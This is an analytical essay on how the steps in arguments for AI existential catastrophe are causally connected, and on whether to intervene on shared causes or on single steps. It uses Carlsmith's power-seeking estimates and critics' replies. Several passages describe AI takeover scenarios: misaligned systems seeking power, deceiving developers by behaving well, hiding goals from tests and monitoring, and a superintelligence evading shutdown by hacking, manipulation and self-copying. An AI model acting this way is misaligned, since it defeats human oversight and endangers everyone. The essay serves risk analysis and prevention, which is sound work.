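# Where to intervene when the steps towards an AI catastrophe are causally connected

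## What are the steps in an argument for AI catastrophe, and how can they be connected?

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe usually consist of a series of steps, each an event or condition that has to occur for the catastrophe to follow. For example, companies build very capable systems, some of those systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and attempts to control them fail. Most of this literature is about existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Writers often estimate the total risk by assigning a probability to each step and multiplying the probabilities.

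Splitting up the argument this way helps people see where they disagree. Using the list to pick the step that looks easiest to prevent is also tempting, but it can go wrong because the steps may not be separate problems. Two steps may share a cause, or one may cause the other, and the listed probabilities can be the same in both cases.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a version of the argument for AI catastrophe that critics and defenders still use. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power (science, hacking, military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He counts such a system as misaligned if it would seek power in unintended ways because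 of problems with its objectives.

The table gives Carlsmith's six steps and his original probabilities. The wording is his, but the short names come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) by the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument. The last column is calculated by multiplying the probabilities.

| Step | What has to happen by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
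|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
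| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he had come to think more likely. He never put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 0.1 per cent to about 40 per cent.

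### What the multiplication gets right and what it leaves out

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is the case. Mathematicians write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A, and the definition guarantees that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

For a further step C, one multiplies by P(C | A and B), and so on for each later step. The rule does not assume that the steps are independent. Carlsmith conditions every step on all the earlier ones, so his multiplication is valid however the steps influence one another, provided that the six probabilities are right.

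This condition is hard to meet, because to estimate the probability of disempowerment, a person has to imagine a world in which the first four steps have already come true and then judge how likely the fifth is. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to do this, and may therefore treat the steps as less correlated than they are.

In an invented example, an AI company's tests before release can miss a dangerous flaw, and its monitoring after release can miss dangerous behaviour. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the tests fail in 50. The monitoring fails in 41 of those 50 and in 9 of the other 50. The probability that both fail is therefore 41 per cent, which is the 50 per cent probability that the tests fail multiplied by the 82 per cent probability that the monitoring fails when the tests have failed. The monitoring fails in 50 futures overall, so multiplying the two unconditional probabilities,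 50 per cent by 50 per cent, would give 25 per cent instead of 41.

At least two mechanisms could have produced those 100 futures. A clean test result may make the company complacent, so that it cuts back its monitoring, while a bad result puts the staff on guard. Or the test results may not affect the monitoring, and both may depend on how hard the systems are to inspect. Suppose inspection is hard in half of the futures, where each lapse has a 90 per cent chance, and easy in the other half, where each has a 10 per cent chance, and the lapses are otherwise independent. The expected counts are the same: 41 futures with both lapses, 9 with only failed tests, 9 with only failed monitoring and 41 with neither.

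Improving the tests so that they always catch the flaw would affect monitoring differently under the two mechanisms. If the mechanism was complacency, monitoring improves too, because the staff know they have something to look for, but if it was the difficulty of inspection, monitoring fails as often as before. A partial improvement can raise the 82 per cent, because tests that improve only where inspection is easy still fail in the futures where inspection is hard and monitoring is also likely to fail. The original product was correct under either mechanism, so nobody could have used it to tell the two apart.

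### Shared causes and direct links

In that example, the difficulty of inspection is a shared cause, a factor that makes two or more steps more likely. The complacency is a direct link, where one step happening changes the probability of another. Carlsmith's report contains both, though he does not label them this way.

Competitive pressure, the incentive to develop or release AI sooner or with less care because rivals may do so first, is a shared cause of several steps. In Carlsmith's discussion of alignment difficulty, it makes developers more willing to deploy systems they know may be misaligned. In his discussion of power-seeking, he expects the less responsible developers to go ahead despite the danger and the others to feel pressure to follow "or get left behind". Competitive pressure also bears on disempowerment, because making AI safe takes money or reduces performance (a safety tax).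 This puts anyone who does it at a disadvantage, including people trying to use safe AI systems to contain unsafe ones. Carlsmith concludes that an adequate response to such failures would probably have to deal with one or more of the basic factors that produced them, including the strong incentives and the number of actors able to take the risk.

His estimates also contain a direct link from incentives to alignment difficulty. When he shortens the argument to three steps in an appendix and drops the one about incentives, his figure for alignment difficulty falls from 40 to 35 per cent, because without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. If the figure is 40 per cent in the 80 per cent of cases with strong incentives, and 35 per cent on average, it must be about 15 per cent in the remaining cases. (This is very rough, since he rounded everything to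 the nearest five.) The jump is larger at the next step, where Carlsmith writes that the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" once people are building misaligned systems that look worth deploying. A direct link can also make a later step less likely, for example when a serious accident frightens governments into acting.

Some correlations between steps matter for forecasting but can't guide the choice of intervention, because they have no cause that anyone could act on. Thorstad points out that the leading arguments for alignment difficulty and for power-seeking both rest on instrumental convergence, the thesis that, roughly, power is useful for a wide variety of goals and many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it. If a strong form of the thesis is true, both steps become more likely, but it is a general claim about agents that no law or research grant can make false.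 Carlsmith made a related point in an exchange with one of his reviewers. How easy alignment is, how soon advanced AI arrives and how well society responds seem to him largely unconnected in the world itself, and they are correlated in his estimates mainly because certain pessimists might be right about things in general.

### Observing a factor and setting it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the modern theory of causation around the difference between observing that a factor has some value and intervening to give it that value. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) gives the example that even complete data on how often symptoms and diseases occur together do not show whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease.

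The standard notation distinguishes the two questions. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, setting X means deleting every arrow that points into X, as *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) explains, because an external mechanism now fixes its value. Only factors downstream of X can then change. The two probabilities may be close, but *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that in principle they can differ by any amount, and that deriving one from the other requires assumptions about the causal structure.

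Suppose an analyst learns that an AI company has voluntarily delayed a release by six months to finish its safety tests. The delay is evidence that competitive pressure is weak, and so a reason to expect more care from other companies as well. If a court had ordered the same delay, the order would explain it, and the analyst would have no reason to think that other companies were under less pressure than before.

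The 15 per cent figure for alignment difficulty without strong incentives has the same problem. Carlsmith doubts the incentives mainly because planning and strategic awareness may not be very useful for most tasks, so the figure describes a world in which they are not. A heavy tax on planning systems would weaken the incentives in a world where such systems are useful and people still want them. Some of the fall from 40 to 15 per cent might carry over to that world, but Carlsmith did not design the estimates to show how much, and they do not.

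### Steps that must all occur, and routes of which one is enough

A route is one complete way for a catastrophe to happen. Carlsmith's route requires all six of its steps, so permanently preventing any one of them closes it. He accepts that other routes may stay open and calls his 5 per cent estimate a lower bound, since developers might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios outside his steps. That adjustment still excludes catastrophes in which nothing seeks power, or in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

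Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) put more weight on this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they treat misaligned systems, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as distinct ways a catastrophe could begin. They argue that blocking an essential transition can lower the risk from its own pathway, but that a claim about overall risk must also consider alternative routes and the vulnerabilities that several routes share. They estimate no probabilities, so their paper is a useful caution about structure but doesn't help estimate how much risk lies outside Carlsmith's route.

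A shared cause raises the total risk when two items are steps on one route to catastrophe, and lowers it when they are separate routes. In the invented figures for the AI company, if catastrophe requires both lapses, their correlation raises the risk from the 25 per cent that independence would imply to 41 per cent. If either lapse alone is enough, the correlation lowers the risk from 75 per cent to 59 per cent, because the lapses now tend to occur in the same futures. An analyst who notices that two items on a list have a common cause therefore cannot tell whether to raise or lower the total without knowing which arrangement applies.

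### The dispute over Carlsmith's decomposition

Critics disagree with Carlsmith about which of these arrangements describes the problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, set out his objections in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which also contains Carlsmith's replies. Soares thinks that multiplying probabilities across several steps biases the answer downwards. A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near one half, which yields about 1.5 per cent for six steps and about 12.5 per cent for three, whatever the subject. He adds that if the early steps have come true, some underlying force probably drives all of them, so the later conditional probabilities should be extreme.

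Soares also reverses the argument, so that survival rather than catastrophe depends on several conditions. Suppose that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers respond to it seriously and competently. Moderate-looking probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent then give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares says that these are not his own numbers. He uses them to show that assigning moderate probabilities to each condition produces a low risk when catastrophe needs many things to go wrong, but a high risk when survival needs many things to go right.

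Carlsmith replies that some claims do require many things to be true at once, and that leaving those requirements unstated does not remove them. If an underlying factor drives several steps, he would make it a separate premise. He doubts that survival strictly needs all three of Soares's conditions, since a research community that isn't very competent might still solve the problem if it is easy. But he partly concedes the point about correlation. He had been thinking about revising his estimate for disempowerment, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment may occur together more often than he had assumed.

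The multiplication rule is sound, but Soares objects to how people estimate the probabilities they multiply. His figures suggest that the format matters somewhat. He reached 77 per cent with the three-step version and about 69 per cent with the six-step one, in quick estimates that he did not try to reconcile. That difference is small beside the gap between Carlsmith's 5 per cent and Soares's 77. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about the world. Soares gives alignment difficulty 90 per cent and disempowerment 95 per cent, while Carlsmith gives each 40 per cent.

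Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, objected to its goal. Carlsmith estimates how likely a particular disaster is, whereas Lifland would estimate how likely humanity is to reach a stable state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers it. He thinks Carlsmith's framing leads readers to picture one system or group of systems going wrong, and so to forget how many developers would each have to refrain from deploying such a system. Lifland arrived at 30 per cent using Carlsmith's six steps, and put the risk of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35 to 40 per cent. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a stable state matters, but thought a general focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of well-behaved systems. Whichever estimate is right, if every capable developer is a possible source of the disaster, as Lifland's objection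 suggests, making one company's systems safe removes only one source.

Carlsmith did not try to say which interventions would lower the risk. If competitive pressure drives several of his steps, easing it could make all of them less likely, though a government may find it far harder to change than a single company's testing rules. If the steps mostly cause one another, preventing an early step may also make later ones less likely. A funder or government that can make only one serious effort has to choose between targeting the shared cause and targeting a single step, and the six percentages could be the same in either case.

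## Is it better to act on a shared cause or on a single step?

Acting on a single step can reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as acting on the shared cause. If a catastrophe requires every step, halving the chance of one step halves the risk, and halving the chance of the shared cause may do no more than that. The choice depends mostly on whether an intervention on one step still works under the conditions that make all the steps likely, and on whether the catastrophe could happen some other way.

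### A hard case and an easy case

Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps: a company trains an AI system with harmful goals, its tests before release miss them, its monitoring after release misses the harmful behaviour, and attempts to shut the system down fail. All four depend on how hard AI systems are to inspect. There is a 20 per cent chance of the hard case, where inspection barely works and each step has a probability of 0.9. Otherwise the easy case holds, and each step has a probability of 0.2. Within each case the steps are independent, so only the difficulty of inspection connects them.

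To get the total risk, one multiplies the chance of each case by the chance that all four steps occur in it, and adds the results:

0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.1312 + 0.0013 = 0.1325.

About 99 per cent of this risk comes from the hard case, although only a fifth of the possible futures are hard.

An analyst who overlooked the shared cause would multiply the average probability of each step across the two cases, which is 0.34 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2). That would put the probability of all four steps at 0.34⁴, or 0.013, a tenth of the real figure. People can make the same mistake with evidence about safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming (roughly, hiding its real aims from its developers). Anyone who treats the papers as independent will find them very reassuring,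 but their reviewers may all have the same blind spot. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers doesn't solve this, because people then have to trust the agent's choice.

An analyst who conditions each step on the earlier ones, as Carlsmith does, gets the right total. The probabilities in the last column of this table multiply to 13.25 per cent.

| Steps that have already occurred | Probability of the hard case | Probability of the next step |
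|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 34% |
| One | 53% | 57% |
| Two | 84% | 78% |
| Three | 96% | 87% |

The last column is a poor guide to where to intervene, because all four steps have the same probability within each case. The later steps have higher figures only because each step that occurs is further evidence of the hard case. This makes the first step look fairly easy to stop and the last nearly hopeless. If the analyst had listed the steps in the opposite order, the shutdown would have had 34 per cent and the training 87 per cent.

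### Uniform and selective effects

Multiplying conditional probabilities does suggest a simple way to compare interventions. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three parts. Something causes a catastrophe (with probability c), the catastrophe becomes global (g, given that it has started), and the global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents recovery (e, given that it is global). The probability of extinction is then

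p = c × g × e.

Because p is the product of c, g and e, halving any of the three halves p, so the advice is to compare proportional reductions. The effect of an absolute reduction depends on the other two factors. Lowering c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, which is a lot if the other two defences are weak and very little if they are strong.

Their rule works in the four-step example if the intervention has a uniform effect, meaning that it lowers the step's probability by the same proportion in the hard and easy cases. Suppose the company halves the chance that its tests miss the harmful goals, from 0.9 to 0.45 in the hard case and from 0.2 to 0.1 in the easy case. Both parts of the sum halve, so the total risk also halves, however strongly the steps are correlated.

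An intervention has a selective effect if it works mainly in easy cases. For example, a new test might always catch harmful goals in systems that are easy to inspect but make no difference in others. This would lower the average chance that the tests fail from 0.34 to 0.18, a fall of 47 per cent, but lower the total risk only from 0.1325 to 0.1312, a fall of 1 per cent.

| Intervention | Average probability of the step | Total risk | Reduction in total risk |
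|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 13.25% | |
| Halve one step in both cases | 17% | 6.6% | 50% |
| Eliminate one step in easy cases only | 18% | 13.1% | 1% |
| Eliminate one step in hard cases only | 16% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Halve the chance of the hard case | 27% (every step) | 6.7% | 49% |

The new test barely helps because the futures in which it prevents a failure were already fairly safe. Once it is in use, the tests fail only in hard cases, so each later step has a 90 per cent probability given the steps before it, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.18 × 0.9³, or 0.1312. The first factor has nearly halved, but the others have risen, which offsets most of the reduction. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues' rule assumes that the other factors stay the same, and they acknowledge that they left out interactions between the layers.

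More generally, suppose an intervention multiplies the probability of one step by a in hard cases and by b in easy cases. Then, in this example,

new total risk = old total risk × (0.99a + 0.01b)

new average for the step = old average × (0.53a + 0.47b).

The weights in the first line are the shares of catastrophes that happen in hard and easy cases. The weights in the second line are the shares of all occurrences of the step that happen in those cases, including the many that lead to nothing worse. A company that judges its tests by how often they fail is using the second set of weights, and will overestimate the value of a test that works only in easy cases by a factor of about 47.

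Correlation alone therefore doesn't weaken an intervention on a required step. An intervention that blocks the step in every case, hard or easy, makes both a and b zero and removes the whole risk, however strongly the steps are correlated. But people will often have tried the intervention only in favourable conditions, so they will know b much better than a.

### Making the hard case rarer or milder

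Halving the chance of the hard case, from 0.2 to 0.1, cuts the total risk by 49 per cent. This is slightly worse than halving a single step uniformly, which may be surprising given that the shared cause affects all four steps. But nearly all the risk comes from the hard case, where it is

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9.

The chance of the hard case is one of five factors multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the product. Carlsmith in effect proposed writing the product this way when he told Soares that he would turn an underlying factor into a separate premise.

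The better target, then, is whichever factor people can cut by the larger proportion for the same effort. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a probability close to 100 per cent may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly cause a global one, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead of on stopping the damage from spreading. In the four-step example, the hard case has a probability of 0.2 and each step within it has a probability of 0.9. Lowering the probability of the hard case to 0.15 cuts the total risk by 25 per cent, while lowering the probability of one step to 0.8 cuts it by 11 per cent.

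That favours the shared cause, but only as a rule of thumb. A reliable way to shut systems down might be easy to develop, and it might be impossible to make AI systems easier to inspect.

An intervention can also make the steps less likely in the hard case without changing how likely the hard case is. Better inspection tools might help somewhat even with the most opaque systems, lowering the probability of a step in the hard case from 0.9 to 0.7. If this happens at one step, the total risk falls by 22 per cent. If it happens at all four, the total risk falls by 63 per cent, because the gains compound and 0.7⁴ is about 37 per cent of 0.9⁴. An intervention on a single step would have to lower that step's hard-case probability to about 0.33 to achieve the same reduction.

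Four separate interventions would achieve the same 63 per cent. Acting on the shared cause is attractive because one effort may replace four, but this advantage disappears if the effort lowers each step too little. Lowering the probability of all four steps from 0.9 to 0.85 cuts the risk by 20 per cent, slightly less than lowering one of them to 0.7. A funder choosing between a modest improvement to every step and a large improvement to one can't decide by counting how many steps each option affects.

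Evaluating a single step can also undervalue work on the shared cause. When the chance of the hard case halves, each step's average probability falls only from 0.34 to 0.27, or about 21 per cent. Someone who studied only the company's tests would see a modest improvement and miss that the total risk had halved.

Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues call shared causes "underlying risk factors". A regional war may never come close to threatening extinction, but it can hinder international cooperation and so weaken many defences. They call it an open question whether additional resources would do the most good by reducing specific risks, groups of risks or underlying factors.

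### Does only the hard case matter?

If 99 per cent of the risk lies in the hard case, one could argue that people should ignore the easy one. John Wentworth (2022) makes this argument about AI safety research in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that humanity probably survives if this works for AI, so he argues that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on worlds where it doesn't work, for instance because capabilities jump suddenly or because a system behaves well to deceive its developers.

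Wentworth applies the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate an AI system's behaviour and developers train the system to earn better ratings. Companies already have commercial reasons to fix problems that their customers and engineers can see. In Wentworth's view, safety researchers who work on the method add nothing even in the worlds where it succeeds, since those worlds would have been fine without them, which makes their work an extreme case of a selective effect.

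A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth had assumed only two kinds of world. The commenter suggested that difficulty might vary along a spectrum, with worlds in the middle where the method works only because researchers developed it in advance, or where it fails but early failures lead to better techniques. Wentworth replied that such worlds are rare enough to neglect. He is nearly certain that trial and error will fail, and if he is wrong, he expects ordinary commercial activity to be enough.

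Suppose we add a middle case to the four-step example, so that 20 per cent of futures are still hard, 20 per cent are in the middle, where each step has a probability of 0.7, and 60 per cent are easy. The total risk is now 18 per cent. Eliminating one step everywhere except in the hard case cuts this risk by 27 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when there was no middle case.

So Wentworth's argument is valid if he is right about the distribution, but neither he nor the commenter has data on it. His main evidence is a set of analogies, such as leaded petrol, which harmed people for decades because a short laboratory test could not have revealed the damage. These analogies make it plausible that trial and error sometimes fails, but they don't show that it is nearly certain to fail, or that the middle of the distribution is almost empty.

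*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a blog post written in reply, accepts that most of the risk lies where trial and error fails. But it argues that preparing for a world where scientists have to get AI right at the first attempt is likely to achieve little, because they have hardly ever solved a major problem without experimenting. It recommends making that world less likely. Developers could, for instance, build secure simulated environments for testing dangerous systems, or keep some tests that they never train a system to pass and abandon the whole process if it fails one. In the example, this means trying to lower the 0.2 instead of one of the 0.9s.

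The obvious objection is that we may not be able to change whether trial and error works. The post replies that nobody knows whether we can, and that a world where nothing could help is unlikely because every possible approach would have to fail. The first point is reasonable, but the second comes close to treating the approaches as independent. If capabilities jumped from harmless to uncontrollable overnight, that jump could defeat all the approaches that rely on testing, however many there were.

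*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later response to Wentworth, discusses whether developers who have a fairly powerful system more or less under control could improve it carefully, one step at a time, until it fully accepted correction. But according to the response, trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction is reckless and likely to fail.

### When one route is enough

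The four steps in the example all have to occur. The results change if there are two complete routes to catastrophe and either is sufficient. Suppose that each route has a probability of 0.5 in the hard case and 0.05 in the easy case, that the routes are independent within each case, and that the hard case still has a probability of 0.2. The chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is

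0.2 × (1 − 0.5²) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.15 + 0.078 = 0.228.

Completely blocking one route leaves the other, which has an average probability of 0.14, so the total risk falls by 39 per cent. If the routes had the same averages but were independent, the total risk would have started at 0.26 and blocking one would have cut it by 46 per cent. Correlation does weaken the intervention here, because in many of the hard futures where the blocked route would have led to catastrophe, the other still does.

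Helping only in easy cases is also less of a waste with alternative routes than with required steps. Closing one route only in easy cases takes 4 percentage points off that route's average probability and 3.8 points off the total risk. Closing it only in hard cases takes 10 points off the average but only 5 off the total. An improvement to one route is worth most where the other routes are unlikely to lead to catastrophe, whereas an improvement to a required step is worth most where the other steps are likely to occur.

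Suppose humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one threat and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, independent threat. Raising the 4 to 9 is better than raising the 40 to 80, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 per cent rather than 3.2. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested whether people understand this by asking participants to divide a budget between several independent threats. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive.

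The effect is much weaker when the threats are small. In an online discussion of the study, Elga calculated that if the chances of survival are 90 and 99 per cent, a small improvement to the lower one is worth only 10 per cent more than the same improvement to the higher one. The interaction between the two routes in the example therefore hardly matters in the easy case, where each has a probability of 0.05, but matters a great deal in the hard case.

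With two routes, halving the chance of the hard case cuts the total risk by 29 per cent. That is better than halving one route uniformly (19 per cent) but worse than blocking it completely (39 per cent). The comparison shifts as the number of routes grows:

| Number of routes | Block one completely | Halve the chance of the hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 39% | 29% |
| Three | 21% | 25% |
| Five | 10% | 20% |

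When there are many routes to catastrophe, it is better to act on the shared cause than on a single step, unless one step is part of every route. If every route depended on a failure of monitoring, for example, perfect monitoring would block them all, however many there were.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, describes many routes to catastrophe. He lists far more conditions for survival than the three in his comments on Carlsmith. For example, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and organisations must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Failure to meet almost any one condition could be enough for catastrophe, although he allows that success in one area might make up for failure in another.

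Soares accepts that these failures are correlated through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He says this competence is the only variable he knows of that could overturn his whole argument. If humanity quickly became much more competent about advanced AI than it seems to be about everything else, many of the requirements could be met together. He doesn't expect this, and cites the American government's response to Covid as a reason for pessimism. If Soares is right about how the requirements are related, fixing one item on his list would do little, and he thinks the change that would help most is very unlikely.

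The structure of Soares's argument does not establish his conclusion that catastrophe is more than 90 per cent likely. *ai doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to Soares, points out that an outcome can depend on many conditions and still be likely. If ten things have to go right and each has a 99 per cent chance given the others, they all go right about 90 per cent of the time. The reply agrees that many of Soares's requirements are far from certain, but describes others as quite likely, particularly if the rest go well.

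### The "checkpoints for intervention" argument

A popular argument against worrying about AI catastrophe relies on the number of steps leading to it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. They assembled it from several people's remarks and don't claim that any of those people holds all of it.

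The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is simple: "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost everything, would still need people to supply its energy and computer chips until the whole economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk himself, mainly from people who misuse AI.)

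Swoboda and his colleagues turn these remarks into five checkpoints. People decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the economy fully, whether to give the superintelligence access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes threatening. According to the argument, people can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at every checkpoint.

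If all five were required steps, the argument would be right that reliably blocking one of them is enough. But having an opportunity to intervene doesn't guarantee a high chance of success, and five opportunities are much safer than one only if they don't fail together. Suppose that people fail at each checkpoint with the probabilities from the four-step example. They then fail at all five with a probability of 12 per cent, whereas multiplying the averages would give 0.5 per cent. Five independent checkpoints with that average would bring the risk below 1 per cent, but when some futures are hard it would take 29, because each checkpoint stops only a tenth of the hard futures that reach it.

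The reply from Swoboda and colleagues gives a reason to think the last four checkpoints would fail together. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate or impersonate people, break into military networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. Its ability is a shared cause of failure at all four. Some of the checkpoints may not be required steps. If the system can hack its way to the weapons, a government's refusal to grant it access will not keep it from using them.

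This reply is convincing about a superintelligence, but largely because of how Swoboda and his colleagues define one. A system that greatly exceeds people in planning, persuasion and nearly everything else will, almost by definition, get around the obstacles people put in its way. A less capable system might still be dangerous, but its dependence on power stations and chip factories could give people a chance to stop it. The late checkpoints probably work only against weaker systems, so their value depends on how much of the risk comes from those systems. Swoboda and his colleagues do not estimate that share.

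They consider the first checkpoint more promising, though it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate in not building it. Recognition is difficult because AI systems have gained new abilities unexpectedly, and competitive pressure gives companies a reason to play down the danger. They note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for in 2023. That is some evidence against relying on voluntary restraint, but the request was an open letter that nobody could enforce. It is much weaker evidence of what companies would do after a serious accident or under a legal order.

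A superintelligence can cause a catastrophe only if somebody builds one, so holding the first checkpoint would remove all of that risk. That would require every developer able to build one to follow Pinker's advice, and each developer is a separate route. If there were five, with the probabilities used for the routes above, persuading one to stop would cut the risk by 10 per cent. If intense competitive pressure were what made all five likely to go ahead, halving the chance of that pressure would cut the risk by 20 per cent.

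## Which shared causes of AI risk can anyone change?

Weakening competitive pressure may be very valuable, but only if someone can do it. Some shared causes are beyond anyone's control, and some apparent ones may exist only in a forecaster's beliefs.

A person's estimates for several steps may rise and fall together for at least three reasons. The steps may depend on conditions that people could change, such as how quickly companies develop AI, and a government can act on these directly. The steps may instead depend on a fact that nobody knows yet and nobody can alter, such as how hard it is to align a certain kind of system. A government can only learn this fact. Or the events may be unrelated, and the estimates move together because the person is generally optimistic or pessimistic. Making that person more optimistic would lower the estimates without reducing the risk.

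### Conditions that people can change

Companies and governments create competitive pressure, so in principle they can reduce it, for example with rules that bind every rival at once. They also decide how quickly to build more capable systems. Sienicki and Sienicki describe why the pace might matter by comparing two quantities:

gap = capabilities of AI systems − capacity to control them.

The gap between capability and control widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than people's ability to evaluate, monitor and interrupt the systems. Tests, monitoring and shutdowns all depend on people keeping up, so a fast pace of development could be a shared cause of failure in all three. Slowing development or improving control faster could narrow the gap. But neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap can still leave a safe margin,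 while a constant one can already be dangerous. Nobody can therefore use the formula to calculate how much development would need to slow.

Companies' willingness to accept a safety tax can also change, and it depends partly on the size of the tax. A company that would give up 5 per cent of a system's performance to make it safe might refuse to give up 40. Researchers who reduce the tax can therefore help even if nobody becomes more public-spirited.

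A less obvious shared cause is dependence on the same technology. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if essential institutions rely on the same AI models and infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. To prevent this, a government could require banks, hospitals and power companies to use a variety of suppliers. That would cost money, but it is probably easier than ending an international race.

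These conditions affect one another, so a change to one may not last. Competitive pressure speeds up development and makes companies less willing to pay for safety, so a company that promises to spend more on safety while its rivals are catching up may well break the promise.

### Facts that people can only learn

If a certain way of building AI systems reliably gives them hidden goals, no law can change that. But developers who knew this could try another method or decide not to build the system, so learning about the problem can reduce the risk.

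In the four-step example, where inspection is hard in 20 per cent of futures, the hard case accounts for 99 per cent of the risk. Suppose that a test detects 80 per cent of hard cases and never raises a false alarm, and that everyone halts development when it does raise an alarm. The total risk becomes

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0262 + 0.0013 = 0.0275,

which is 79 per cent lower than before. The systems are exactly as hard to inspect as they were, but in most of the hard futures people no longer go ahead. Almost all of the benefit depends on what they do with the result:

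| Response to an alarm | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|
| Always halt | 79% |
| Halt half of the time | 40% |
| Continue, with enough extra care to lower each step from 0.9 to 0.7 | 50% |
| Continue as before | 0% |

The 79 per cent figure also depends on the halt covering every developer and lasting until somebody finds a safer method. A company that stops for a year and then resumes with the same techniques has only postponed the risk. Competitive pressure gives companies a reason to dispute the result, so the value of learning an unchangeable fact depends heavily on conditions that people can change.

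False alarms would make a halt harder to defend. If the test also raised an alarm in 10 per cent of easy cases, a third of all alarms would be false, because easy cases are four times as common as hard ones. A company with billions of dollars at stake would then have a respectable argument for ignoring any one alarm.

The hard case is also difficult to test for in practice. Inspection barely works in that case, so inspecting a system and finding nothing wrong doesn't rule it out. Developers could instead train a system with a known flaw and see whether inspectors can find it without hints. If the inspectors fail, the developers have learned that inspection is hard. Success is less conclusive, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

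### Links that exist only in the estimates

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates also recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. The recommendation is based on a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who assigned probabilities to six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Their average answers multiply to 18.7 per cent, assuming that somebody builds advanced AI.

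Bates argues that this figure hides how much the respondents disagreed. Bates therefore ran a simulation 5,000 times, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. Just over half of the products were below 3 per cent, because one very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6 per cent, which is the geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives very low probabilities much more influence than a simple average does.

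Picking each answer separately treats the steps as unconnected. The simulation may combine one person's answer about alignment with another person's answer about disempowerment, even if the two hold opposite views about AI in general. Bates acknowledged that strong correlations between the steps would break the method.

A commenter on the essay used two imaginary forecasters to show how badly a simulation can go wrong when it mixes different forecasters' answers. One forecaster gives each of six steps a probability of 10 per cent, and the other gives each 99 per cent. Multiplying the steps gives totals of one in a million and 94 per cent, which average 47 per cent. If a simulation instead picks each step's answer from either forecaster at random, the average product is only 2.6 per cent, because nearly every combination includes some of the low answers.

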